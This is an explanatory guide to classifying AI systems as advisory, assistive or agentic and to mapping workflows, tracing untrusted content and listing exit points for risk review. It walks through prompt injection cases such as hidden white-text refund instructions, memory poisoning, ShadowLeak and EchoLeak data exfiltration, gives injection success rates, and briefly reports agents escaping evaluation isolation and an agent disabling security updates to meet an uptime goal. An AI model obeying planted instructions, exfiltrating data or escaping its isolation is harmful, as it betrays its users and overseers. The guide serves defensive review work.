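# Classifying AI systems as advisory, assistive or agentic to set the depth of risk review

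## The three classes and why a system's reach matters for risk

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) commonly decide how closely to examine each system by starting with how much it can do on its own. Some systems only offer advice. Others prepare actions for a person to approve, and a growing number act without asking about each step. Where a system falls on this range helps to set its depth of review, meaning how much evidence, testing, sign-off and monitoring it must have before and during use. A company that gives every chatbot its heaviest review takes specialists' time away from systems that can move money or delete records.

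### Language models, tools and agents

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own, a model changes nothing outside the conversation. If a user asks it to cancel an order, it may produce a convincing confirmation even though the order still stands.

Developers get round this by connecting the model to tools. A tool is a function the model can call to read data or change something outside itself, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The developers give the model a list of tools with a short description of each. When the model outputs a tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as an order number or an amount, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to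 evaluate agents, describes tools as pulling information from an outside source or pushing information to it. The difference matters a lot for risk because a tool that looks up an order doesn't change it, while one that cancels the order does.

The word "agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition, and they date the inconsistent usage in computer science to the 1970s. Even leading AI companies emphasize different properties. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes working without a person. Anthropic's definition emphasizes that the model chooses the steps, directing its own process and tool use. A system can have one property without the other. For example, its designers may let the model choose every step but require approval before anything takes effect. The model then has considerable path freedom,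 meaning freedom over which steps to take and in what order, but no authority to act alone.

A list of an agentic system's parts is more useful in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, provides one. It describes an agentic system as a language model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, which can work without continuous human intervention. Generative AI, by contrast, produces text, images, audio or video for a person to use.

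Tools and permissions belong to the system, not the model, so two products built on the same model can carry quite different risks. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent had only had permission to install patches, the same model could not have deleted the logs. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which draws on the chipmaker's early work on securing such systems, similarly attributes most of the risk to the tools. It says that where no tool can perform a sensitive or physical action, the main danger from a manipulated model is misinformation.

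### Advisory, assistive and agentic systems

An advisory system gives information or recommendations but cannot act on them; a person carries out any action separately. An assistive system prepares actions, but each one takes effect only after a person approves it. An agentic system takes at least some actions with outside effects without a person approving each one. A system that performs only one kind of such action alone is therefore agentic, even if it waits for approval on nearly everything else. Some cases are still close to the boundary between two classes and need further tests.

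No single standard defines these three names. The closest published scheme is the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has four "scopes". As AWS summarises them, the AI in scope 1 responds but takes no action, and in scope 2 it suggests actions and a person approves each one. Scope 3 covers automated actions with monitoring, and scope 4 covers fully autonomous action. Advisory systems correspond to scope 1, assistive systems to scope 2, and agentic systems to scopes 3 and 4. AWS finds that many organisations most need clarity on the boundary between scopes 2 and 3, which separates assistive from agentic systems.

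Other schemes fit the three classes less neatly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues that names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. A system at the "approver" level is agentic, although the name suggests the assistive class, because it turns to the user only in specified risky situations and otherwise carries on.

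In medicine, the American Medical Association's (AMA's) *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes for medical services, sorts AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An earlier version of the scheme, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides the autonomous category into three levels. At the lowest level, the AI draws conclusions and offers options for diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must act to put them into effect. The AMA calls such a system autonomous, but it is advisory by the definition above if it has no means of acting on its own conclusions.

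Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* also has three categories, but they do not depend on approval: agents that act for one individual, those that act for a department or service, and those that face the public or other outsiders. A reviewer who finds "assistive" or "autonomous" in a supplier's brochure therefore has to ask what happens between the model's output and the action before relying on the label.

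### Origins in research on automation

Engineers were classifying machines by how independently they worked long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' manipulators and sensors. This work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole task to a computer doing it without consulting anyone. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the two researchers had never intended it to.

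Levels five and six, in the middle of the scale, are still useful for sorting AI systems because the line between assistive and agentic falls between them. At level five, the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

A single scale of automation is a poor way to describe a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves other parts to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different extent. A smoke alarm, for instance, gathers and analyses information but leaves people to decide what to do, whereas a sprinkler system also releases the water.

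The three classes follow from the last two functions. Gathering and analysis do not distinguish them, because even an advisory system may do both without help.

| Class | Who makes the final choice | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A person | A person |
| Assistive | A person, who approves or rejects what the system proposes | The system, after approval |
| Agentic | The system, for at least some actions | The system |

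The table omits software that chooses what a person then does, as when a delivery driver follows every turn that a routing program gives. Such a program has no means of acting, so it is advisory. It may still have a lot of influence, and a driver who never questions the route adds little protection against a bad one. Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a clerk who used to make refunds and now confirms those prepared by software has a different job that can go wrong in different ways.

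### Prompt injection and the two conditions for an attack

Gathering information does not affect a system's class, but it exposes the system to attack. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and its architecture does not separate the two. Prompt injection exploits this: someone places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator.

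In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, people use "Do Anything Now" prompts to try to get a model to produce material that its safety training would otherwise block. NVIDIA considers the impact typically limited because such an attack usually affects only the attacker's own session. However, the impact depends on what that session can reach. If a shop's chat assistant can issue refunds, a customer who manipulates it from their own account may still get money they are not owed.

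Indirect prompt injection is more serious. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read while it works for somebody else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. This material is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or data that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware, without any employee clicking on anything. Web search also exposes the model to planted instructions, because the search results become part of the text it works from.

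According to NVIDIA, an attacker can exploit an AI application only if they can get data into the system and that data can trigger an effect further along. A simple system with a sensitive tool can therefore be fairly low-risk if its designers keep untrusted content away from the tool. A system with complete path freedom can also be fairly low-risk if it has no sensitive tools and someone validates its output before use. Once untrusted content enters an agentic system, though, NVIDIA treats every later action as potentially under the attacker's control.

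The three classes mainly concern the second condition. An approval step puts a person between hostile text and its effect, but it doesn't keep that text from reaching the model.

Errors that don't involve an attacker need only the second condition. A model can misread a date, invent a fact or pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. A company that lets its system read only trusted internal records prevents indirect injection, but it still has to account for any mistake the system can act on.

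### An invented example: a shop's customer email

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 customer emails a day and wants a language model to help answer them. Its developers build six tools: read email, look up order, search the carrier's website, draft reply, send reply and issue refund. The first three only read information. The developers then build three versions of the system around the same model.

| Version | How it picks its steps | What happens to the result | Class |
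|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the three reading tools in a fixed order | Staff see a suggested answer, then write the reply and make any refund themselves | Advisory |
| B | Chooses its look-ups at fixed points | The system drafts replies and refunds, and staff confirm them one by one | Assistive |
| C | Chooses its steps freely | The system sends replies, and issues refunds of up to £100, without confirmation | Agentic |

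Path freedom and the authority to act both increase from version A to version C, but only the authority to act determines the class. If version C had to wait for staff to confirm every reply and refund, it would be assistive, however freely it chose its steps.

Suppose a customer emails about a late parcel worth £80 and includes an instruction to refund the order in full, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader won't see it. All three versions read the email, so the first of NVIDIA's conditions holds for all of them. If the model follows the hidden instruction, version A suggests the refund to a member of staff, who would have to open the payment system and make it by hand. Version B adds an £80 refund to the queue for confirmation, and the shop relies on whoever confirms it to spot the problem. Version C sends the money, and the refund may go unnoticed until an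 accountant checks the books.

The same comparison applies without an attacker. If the model confuses two orders in one email out of every hundred, it makes ten mistakes a day. Version C sends ten customers a wrong reply, perhaps with a refund that belonged to somebody else. Version B gives staff ten wrong drafts, which they can reject. Version A shows staff ten wrong suggestions, and anyone who trusts one will send the customer a wrong answer in their own words.

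## Mapping the workflow and tracing untrusted content

The hidden refund instruction reached the shop's model in a customer's email, where most reviewers would look first. But the system also reads order records and a carrier's website, and people outside the shop can write to parts of both. A workflow map is a diagram or table of every step, data source, model call, tool and output in a system, so it shows all of these routes together.

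### Drawing the map

A reviewer can draw the map in five steps:

1. List everything the system uses or does, from the event that starts it to its last output: steps, data sources, model calls, tools, stored memory and outputs.
2. Draw an arrow wherever information passes from one item to another.
3. Beside each source, write down who can create or change its content.
4. Mark the entry points, which are the places where untrusted content can reach the model.
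5. Follow the arrows from each entry point and mark everything they lead to.

In a workflow map, the arrows showing where information flows matter as much as the items it lists. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from organisations including Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents. In all eleven, the system failed to control where information flowed.

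The third step needs the most care, because people other than a source's owner can often write to it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agentic systems, lists the attackers a reviewer should consider. An attacker may be an ordinary user of the system, someone inside the organisation, or the supplier of a component the system depends on. An attacker may also control a web page or document that the system reads, or have taken over an outside service that it trusts, such as the carrier's website.

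For the shop, the third and fourth steps give the following table.

| Source | Who can write to it | Entry point? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer emails, including subject lines and attachments | Anyone who has the shop's address | Yes |
| Order records: items, prices, dates | The shop's staff and software | No |
| Order records: names, addresses, delivery notes | Customers | Yes |
| Carrier's website | The carrier, and anyone who gains access to the site | Yes |
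| Returns policy | The shop's managers | No |
| Developers' instructions to the model | The shop's developers | No |

The order database takes up two rows because different people write to different fields. A single row marked "internal" would leave out the delivery notes, where customers can type anything. The returns policy counts as trusted only while managers alone can edit it. If the shop moves it to a shared document that suppliers can also edit, the answer in the last column becomes "yes".

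### Entry points that are easy to miss

Some entry points look like the organisation's own data, and others hardly look like text at all.

Some systems, for example, save notes from one session and read them back in later ones, and a reviewer may mistake those notes for the user's own preferences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. An attacker could plant instructions there through a document or website that the app read. A single exposure was enough for the app to keep sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server. A stored note is therefore only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy content the model had read when it wrote the note.

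A search index can hold planted text in the same way. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for the passages closest to a question and adds them to the model's input. A planted document may sit in the collection for months before the system retrieves it. The map should show one arrow for documents going into the index and another for passages coming out, since the people who control the first may know nothing about the second.

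Tool results are easy to miss as a source of untrusted content because people think of a tool as a way for the model to act. The shop's order look-up tool is trustworthy software, but it returns delivery notes that a stranger wrote.

Untrusted content can also enter through small fields. The sender of an attachment chooses its file name, and a system that lists attachments for the model includes that name even if it never opens the file. Anyone who can send a meeting invitation can put text in a calendar entry's title. A reviewer who asks only which documents the model reads will probably miss both.

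Messages from an agent that reads web pages deserve the same suspicion as the web pages themselves. For example, the shop's purchasing department might run an agent that reads suppliers' emails and sends a daily summary to the customer service system. The summary comes from a colleague's software over an internal connection, but a supplier may have influenced every line.

Finally, an organisation can install an entry point itself. Agents often accept add-ons, sometimes called skills, which contain instructions, code or both. In May 2026 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued an advisory on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that the agency listed third-party skills and memory poisoning among the risks, and told individuals to install skills only from trusted sources. It also quotes a warning that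 accepting the risks of broader capabilities should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked default settings. A map therefore has to include both what came with the product and what the organisation added.

The map is more useful if it shows how long planted text would last at each entry point. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's taxonomy, an instruction in an ordinary prompt lasts for the session, while one in a search index or in memory persists and can affect later sessions. A compromised add-on can come back with each update. Deleting a malicious email from the shop's inbox does not remove a note the model has already saved from it.

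### How path freedom changes the map

The five steps work for any system, but the finished map depends on how freely the model chooses its route. NVIDIA uses this freedom to sort systems into four levels of autonomy. The levels don't measure authority to act, so they don't replace the three classes.

At level 0, one request leads to one call to one model. A level 1 system makes several calls in an order set by its designers, which neither the user's input nor the model's output can change. At level 2, the model makes choices at fixed points, such as which of several databases to search, but the workflow never loops back. A level 3 system can loop. The model decides whether, when and how to use its tools, revises its plan and decides when it has finished.

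Version A of the shop's system, which runs three reading tools in a fixed order, is at level 1. It has one path, which the reviewer can draw as a single line.

Version B is at level 2. Suppose it has three decision points, and at each one the model can look up an order, search the carrier's website or do neither. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths. Nobody can predict which path a particular email will take, but a reviewer can list all 27 in an afternoon and study the risky ones. If the concern is the carrier's website, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths never use it, and the other 19 need a closer look.

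Version C is at level 3. With six tools to choose from at every step, a ten-step run can follow 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 different sequences. A reviewer checking one per second, nonstop, would need about 700 days. If the model can stop after any number of steps up to ten, the total rises to 72,559,410. With a seventh tool, there are more than 282 million ten-step sequences alone. The true totals are higher still, because these counts leave out the details the model passes to each tool, such as which order to refund and how much. Most of the sequences are absurd, like ten refunds in a row, but a reviewer cannot dismiss them for that reason, since an absurd sequence may be exactly what an attacker wants.

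| NVIDIA level | What the model chooses | Shop version | Number of paths | Form of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: there is one call | None | 1 | One box with an input and an output |
| 1 | Nothing: the order is fixed | A | 1 | A single line |
| 2 | One option at each fixed point | B | 27 | A branching diagram with every path listed |
| 3 | Every step, and when to stop | C | 60,466,176 in ten steps | Components and the connections between them |

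At level 3 the reviewer draws the connections instead of listing paths. Version C needs only twelve arrows, one in each direction between the model and each of its six tools. This map shows what can reach what, but not what will happen in a given run, so it's safest to assume that anything the model reads may affect anything it does afterwards.

NVIDIA treats a higher level as a sign of less predictable behaviour, which makes the effect of untrusted data harder to assess. A higher level does not in itself mean higher risk. NVIDIA contrasts this approach with that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face's scale combines the complexity of the workflow with the risks of its tools. A combined scale is quicker to use, but assessing the two separately lets the reviewer see which problem to fix.

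### Taint tracing

The fifth step of the procedure, following the arrows from each entry point, is the beginning of taint tracing. The idea is to mark everything that untrusted content has touched and to check for that mark before anything sensitive happens. In full, it works like this:

1. Label every source as trusted or untrusted, using the map.
2. When the system reads from an untrusted source, mark the run as tainted.
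3. Pass the mark on to every later model output, tool call and tool result.
4. When the system is about to use a sensitive tool, look for the mark.
5. If the mark is there, block the tool or ask a person to authorise its use again.

Programmers have long used the technique against attacks on databases, marking the characters that came from a user so that the database never treats them as commands. Ordinary software copies characters intact, so the marks can stay on the right ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a language model combines all its inputs, and that working out which source affected which part of the output is still a research problem. If a model reads nine trusted documents and one untrusted web page, the cautious course is to mark its entire answer as untrusted.

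At levels 1 and 2, a reviewer can trace untrusted content on paper before the system runs. In version A, the email is tainted. If the model reads it and decides which order to look up, the look-up is tainted too, and so are the search of the carrier's website and the suggested answer.

The developers can improve on this by changing the workflow. Suppose order numbers have eight digits, which is too few to carry an instruction. Ordinary software, without a model, can extract the number, reject anything that isn't eight digits and check that the order belongs to the sender's address. The software then fetches the price and delivery date directly from the database, leaves out the delivery notes, and shows staff the price and date beside the model's suggestion. The suggestion is still tainted because the model has read the email, but staff now have clean facts to compare it with, and the reviewer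 can confirm this from the diagram. NVIDIA finds that reordering the steps is often enough at level 1. It considers a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool particularly risky when it passes through a language model.

Version B takes more work, but the method is the same. The reviewer traces the marks along all 27 possible paths.

This stops working at level 3 because the loops let a mark spread from any step to any other. Suppose a staff member gives version C a job directly, with no customer email, and the run goes as follows.

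| Step | What version C does | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives a request from staff to sort out a delayed order | Clean |
| 2 | Looks up the order, without the delivery notes | Clean |
| 3 | Searches the carrier's website | Tainted |
| 4 | Looks up a second order | Tainted |
| 5 | Tries to issue a refund | Tainted, so the software stops and asks a person |

The second and fourth steps use the same tool and read the same trusted fields. The fourth is tainted only because the model chose it after reading an outside website, which may have contained instructions to take that step. In another run the model might skip the website, and the refund would then go through without a check. A diagram drawn beforehand can't show which steps are clean, so software has to track taint while the system runs. NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" at level 3 in the general case, but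 still recommends it there, applied at the time of use.

That software has to be separate from the model. If the model kept its own record of what it had read, a planted instruction could cause it to erase the record. The marks also have to be stored with the data, because if a tainted run saves a note to memory without its mark, the note will look untainted to later runs.

The main drawback of cautious tracing is that it marks so much as tainted. When version C answers customer emails, each of its 1,000 daily runs starts with an email and is therefore tainted from the first step. Asking a person to authorise each tainted reply would mean 1,000 requests a day, and the tracing would add no information. Tracing is far more useful when only some runs touch outside content. If an internal system does 200 jobs a day and 30 involve a web search, tracing limits the extra checks to those 30.

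### How often injected instructions succeed

Mapping the workflow and tracing untrusted content are worth the effort because models don't reliably ignore planted instructions. They have become much better at it, though the results depend heavily on the test.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides the broadest evidence, from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer control. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts). Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so changing supplier may not protect an organisation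 from them.

The success rate of a single attack understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark that uses very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the competition figure, and the rate rose with further attempts. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from the system card (the developer's account of its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder later covered the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

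| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

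The rows for Opus 4.6 are the most useful to someone with a workflow map. Against the same model, attacks that never worked in the coding environment mostly worked in the graphical interface if the attacker could try 200 times. A reviewer who finds a supplier's figure for the attack success rate therefore needs to check that the test resembles the entry points on the map, because a result from a coding test is weak evidence about a system that clicks through web pages.

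The Opus 4.5 figures are also somewhat reassuring. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so some scenarios evidently resist repeated attacks much better than others.

Opus 5 is a large improvement. Besides the result in the table, attacks on it failed in all 129 scenarios of a test with browser agents. Its 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark beat the 2.6% of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which Anthropic had reported shortly before as the best result yet. Still, no successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. And 15 attempts are not many when each takes only an email. If the 2.0% rate carried over to shops like the one in the example, an attacker who sent 15 emails to each of 100 shops would expect to succeed at about two.

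Researchers disagree more about how to design systems in light of these numbers than about the numbers themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and concludes that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits from outside. The newest results cast some doubt on the conjecture but hardly weaken the advice. A shop that can trace and block a tainted refund is protected whether the model resists 95% of attacks or 99.9%, and it doesn't have to revise its design each time someone finds a new attack.

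Attackers keep finding new tricks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection, Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agents, which include both the model and the software around it. Results from such tests should be closer to what a deploying organisation needs. Any attack success rate in a review file should be listed with its date, the number of attempts and the kind of system attacked.

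### Singapore's addendum

Government guidance has begun to adopt these methods. CSA published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, along with a companion guide of practical measures. It then drafted an addendum for agentic systems, consulted the public from 22 October to 31 December 2025, and released the addendum as *Securing Agentic AI* on 17 June 2026. The addendum is informational, and organisations do not have to follow it.

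CSA's risk assessment starts with a system's capabilities. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company that responded to the consultation, welcomed the division of capabilities into cognitive, interaction and operational ones, which are roughly what the system can work out, what it can communicate with and what it can do. The company also supported the draft's use of autonomy levels and its workflow analysis, in which an organisation maps the workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness, then selects controls for the relevant stages of the system's life cycle. The draft included taint tracing and illustrated workflow maps.

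CSA applies the method to several kinds of system, including coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding. Onboarding is a useful example because much of the material comes from the applicant. In this invented case, a bank opens accounts for small businesses. An applicant uploads forms and identity documents, and a model extracts the names and addresses. The system checks these against a company register and a sanctions list, then searches the web for bad news about the owners. The model writes a summary of the risks, and a tool either opens the account or passes the case to staff.

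The bank's reviewer begins by identifying who can write to each source. Applicants control the documents and their file names. Businesses supply many of their own entries in the company register, and almost anyone can publish a web page about a business owner. A government maintains the sanctions list, and the bank writes its own rules for accepting clients. The reviewer therefore treats the documents, register and web search as entry points for untrusted content.

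Next the reviewer traces what the untrusted documents can affect. The model reads them, so they can affect the names it extracts, the searches that use those names, the summary and the decision to open an account. An instruction hidden in an uploaded document could lead the model to describe the applicant as low-risk, and the tool would act on that description.

To fix the weakness shown on the map, the bank can have the applicant type the owners' names into a form. Ordinary software can then compare the names with the sanctions list and send any match straight to staff. The result never passes through the model, so hidden text can't turn a match into a pass. An applicant could still type a false name, so the bank also needs to check identity documents. The summary would still depend on untrusted pages.

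The form of the map also depends on whether the bank or the model decides the order of the steps. If the bank fixes the order, the system is at level 1 and the reviewer can finish the tracing on paper. If the model can repeatedly choose to request another document, search again and rewrite its summary, the workflow has a loop. The system is then at level 3, and the bank needs software that keeps the marks while each application is processed.

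Organisations are likely to want more help with building that software. In AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore praised the inclusion of taint tracing and workflow maps, but asked which measures would identify tainted flows without forcing companies to install "entirely new, resource-intensive systems". It also asked how companies should trace such flows throughout a system's life and how much weight to give this work relative to other controls. It pointed out that trust and criticality may vary with a company's industry and size.

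Levels 1 and 2 need a diagram and some patience, but Level 3 needs software that many companies won't have.

AmChamSG proposed using existing data classification schemes to help define what a company trusts. These schemes are a sensible place to start because they already list the company's data, but most of them grade data by who may read it, whereas taint depends on who could have written it. A customer's medical letter is highly confidential but untrusted, and the company can trust its own press release for this purpose even though it is public. A company that wants to reuse its labels would have to add a second label for the content's origin.

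### Mapping a service from a supplier

Many organisations buy AI services they cannot see inside. They can still map such a service by drawing it as one box, with arrows for what goes in and out. They know, or can find out, which accounts and data they have connected to the service, which permissions they have granted it and what it produces.

Inside the box, it is safest to assume, as at level 3, that any input may affect any output. Suppose the shop buys a customer service product instead of building its own, and gives it access to the mailbox, the order database and refunds. The shop may never learn how the product chooses its steps, but it knows that strangers' emails go in and refunds come out. It therefore has to treat every refund as tainted until the supplier can demonstrate a separation between the two.

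Asking the supplier a few questions will improve the map. Does the service search the web? Does it remember anything between sessions, and can one customer's text end up in another's? Which other companies' models or tools does it call, and which add-ons are active by default? AmChamSG suggested that organisations could use supply chain policy to identify agentic workflows. This is practical because the purchasing department can ask before anyone signs a contract. If the supplier won't answer, the reviewer keeps the cautious assumption and can limit what the service is connected to.

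The customer can also have a tester put a harmless, distinctive word in one input, such as a delivery note, and look for it in replies, saved notes and reports. Wherever the word turns up, the map should have an arrow leading there from that input. The tester learns less from not finding the word, because the model may have read it without repeating it.

### Signs that a map is wrong

The best way to check a workflow map is to compare what its makers believed about the system with what the logs show it did. This requires logs that list every source the system read and every tool it called.

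The clearest sign of a bad map is a source that appears in the logs but not on the map. Suppose the shop's map lists emails, order records and the carrier's website, but a week of logs also contains requests to an image-hosting site. The software that opens emails downloads any linked pictures and passes them to the model, but nobody had thought of them as a data source. The reviewer adds the linked pictures to the map, marks them as an entry point and retraces everything downstream.

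If the tools run in an order that the map rules out, the system probably has more path freedom than its developers thought, and a supposed level 2 system may contain a loop. A permission with no arrow on the map means the system can do something the reviewer has not considered. The developers may be able to remove a tool that is on the map but never appears in the logs, which would leave less to analyse.

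Unintended connections are harder to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A diagram of the intended workflow would not have shown that route. Reviewers should therefore ask the people who run the servers, as well as those who designed the workflow, what else the system could reach.

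A week of clean logs is weak evidence that the shop's system never goes to an unexpected source. The system handles about 7,000 emails a week. If one email in 10,000 sends it to such a source, there is roughly a 50% chance that a week will pass without an example.

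## Finding where actions leave the system

The shop's hidden refund instruction is most dangerous in version C, because that version can pay out money without approval. A workflow map therefore has to show both entry points and exit points, the places where data or an action leaves the system and affects something outside it.

### Listing the exit points

A reviewer can build the list in six steps:

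1. Go through every tool the model can call and mark each one that can write, send, pay, delete, grant access or run code.
2. Add every channel that carries data out as a side effect of another job, such as loading a picture.
3. For each exit, write down whose permission it uses.
4. Write down whom it can affect.
5. Write down its limits and what enforces them.
6. Write down its reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action.

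The list of tools should come from the running system's configuration, since a design document may be incomplete.

A tool can do whatever its account is permitted to do. If the shop's refund tool logs in as the finance manager, it may also be able to change suppliers' bank details, and the payment company's records will show the manager's name beside every refund the tool issues. A separate account that can only issue refunds avoids both problems.

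A limit only belongs in the list if something other than the model enforces it. For example, the payment software can reject any refund above £100. The same limit written only in the model's instructions doesn't qualify, because a planted instruction may override it.

For version C of the shop's system, which has all six tools and uses them without confirmation, the list might look like this.

| Tool | What leaves the system | Whose permission | Whom it can affect | Enforced limits | Reversibility |
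|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Requests for pictures linked in the email | Shared mailbox account | The shop, slightly | None | None, but little is lost |
| Look up order | Nothing | Read-only database account | Nobody directly | Cannot change records | Nothing to undo |
| Search carrier's website | The search text | None needed: the site is public | Customers whose details are in the search | Carrier's site only; any text | None once the text is sent |
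| Draft reply | Nothing until someone opens the draft, when linked pictures load | Shared mailbox account | Staff, and customers whose details are in a picture's address | None on content | Staff can delete the draft, but not recall a request |
| Send reply | A message | Shared mailbox account | Anyone with an email address | None on recipient or number | None; the shop can send a correction |
| Issue refund | Money | Refund-only payment account | The shop and its customers | £100 each, to the card that paid; no daily total | Slow and uncertain: the shop has to ask for the money back |

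The refund tool limits each payment to £100 but has no limit on the total, so even one wrong refund for each of 1,000 emails could cost the shop £100,000 in a day. A daily limit of £500 would cap the loss, and the shop could raise the limit after a few weeks without problems.

The other weakness is that version C can write to anyone. Its developers could let it reply only to the sender, but the sender may be an attacker. If the attacker asks for another customer's address and the model complies, the restricted tool still delivers it to the attacker. The look-up tool should therefore return only orders that belong to the sender, even though it sends nothing outside the system.

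### Exits that designers overlook

The second step is harder than the first because a list of tools doesn't show the side effects that reach outside the system. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that makes a web request can pass stolen data to an attacker. His examples include requests to load an image and links that a user might click.

These exits work because a web address can carry data. When a program requests a page or picture, it sends the address to the host server, which usually records it. Whoever writes the address can add text to the end. If a model adds a customer's phone number, the server's owner can read the number in the record, even if no page exists at that address.

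It therefore matters who wrote the address. When the shop's software opens an email and loads a linked picture, the sender wrote the address, so the request reveals little more than that someone opened the email. If the model writes the address, the address can contain anything the model has read.

Web requests made while reading are easy to miss because reading seems harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail account and the web. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The researchers who demonstrated the attack reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers instead of the user's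 computer, so the user's employer might not have detected it with its own monitoring. An organisation that buys such a service needs to know whether the supplier logs these requests and will share the logs.

Coding tools have the same weakness. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in 2025 on Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with built-in agents. Instructions in one-pixel type on a web page led the model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

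Links leak data more slowly because someone has to click on them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email led Copilot to gather information from the user's inbox and put it into a link as invisible characters. The data left when the user clicked the link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

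Output that another program executes is also an exit. A coding assistant may have no tool for running code, but if a build server runs every file in a folder overnight, anything the assistant saves there will run. Similarly, if the shop exports each day's draft replies to a spreadsheet, a draft that begins with an equals sign may become a formula, and some formulas fetch data from the web. The reviewer has to follow each output to the program that opens it and check what that program does with it.

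### EchoLeak

A later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot didn't need a click. Copilot summarises documents, drafts emails and answers questions about an organisation's files. It could not send an email on its own, so a reviewer who checked only its tools might have concluded that data had no way out. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found one, which became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how the attack worked:

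1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes a picture in its answer, with confidential data in the picture's address.
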